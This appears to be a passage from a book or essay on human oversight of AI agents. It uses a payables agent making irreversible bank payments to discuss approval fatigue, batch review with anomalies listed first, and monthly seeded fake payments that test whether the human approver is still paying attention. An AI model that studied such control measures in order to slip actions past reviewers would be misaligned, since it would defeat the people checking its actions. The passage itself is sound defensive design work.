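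Some agents take irreversible actions all day. The payables agent makes 20 payments a day, and all of them may be impossible to recover once the bank releases them. A prompt for each payment would mean about 440 prompts a month, nearly all for genuine invoices, and the clerk would soon be approving them by reflex.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests reviewing related actions as a batch, with a second person checking the consequential ones. The payables company's daily batch approval fits this advice, and the company should require that approval even when nothing looks unusual. The screen could list any anomalous payments first, with the reason for flagging beside each.

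The company could test whether the clerk is still paying attention by adding a fake payment to the batch once a month, one that the payment system will never release, and recording whether the clerk stops it. Monthly tests would take a long time to give a reliable estimate of how often the clerk catches bad payments, but two or three misses in a row would justify changing the screen or bringing in a second reviewer.
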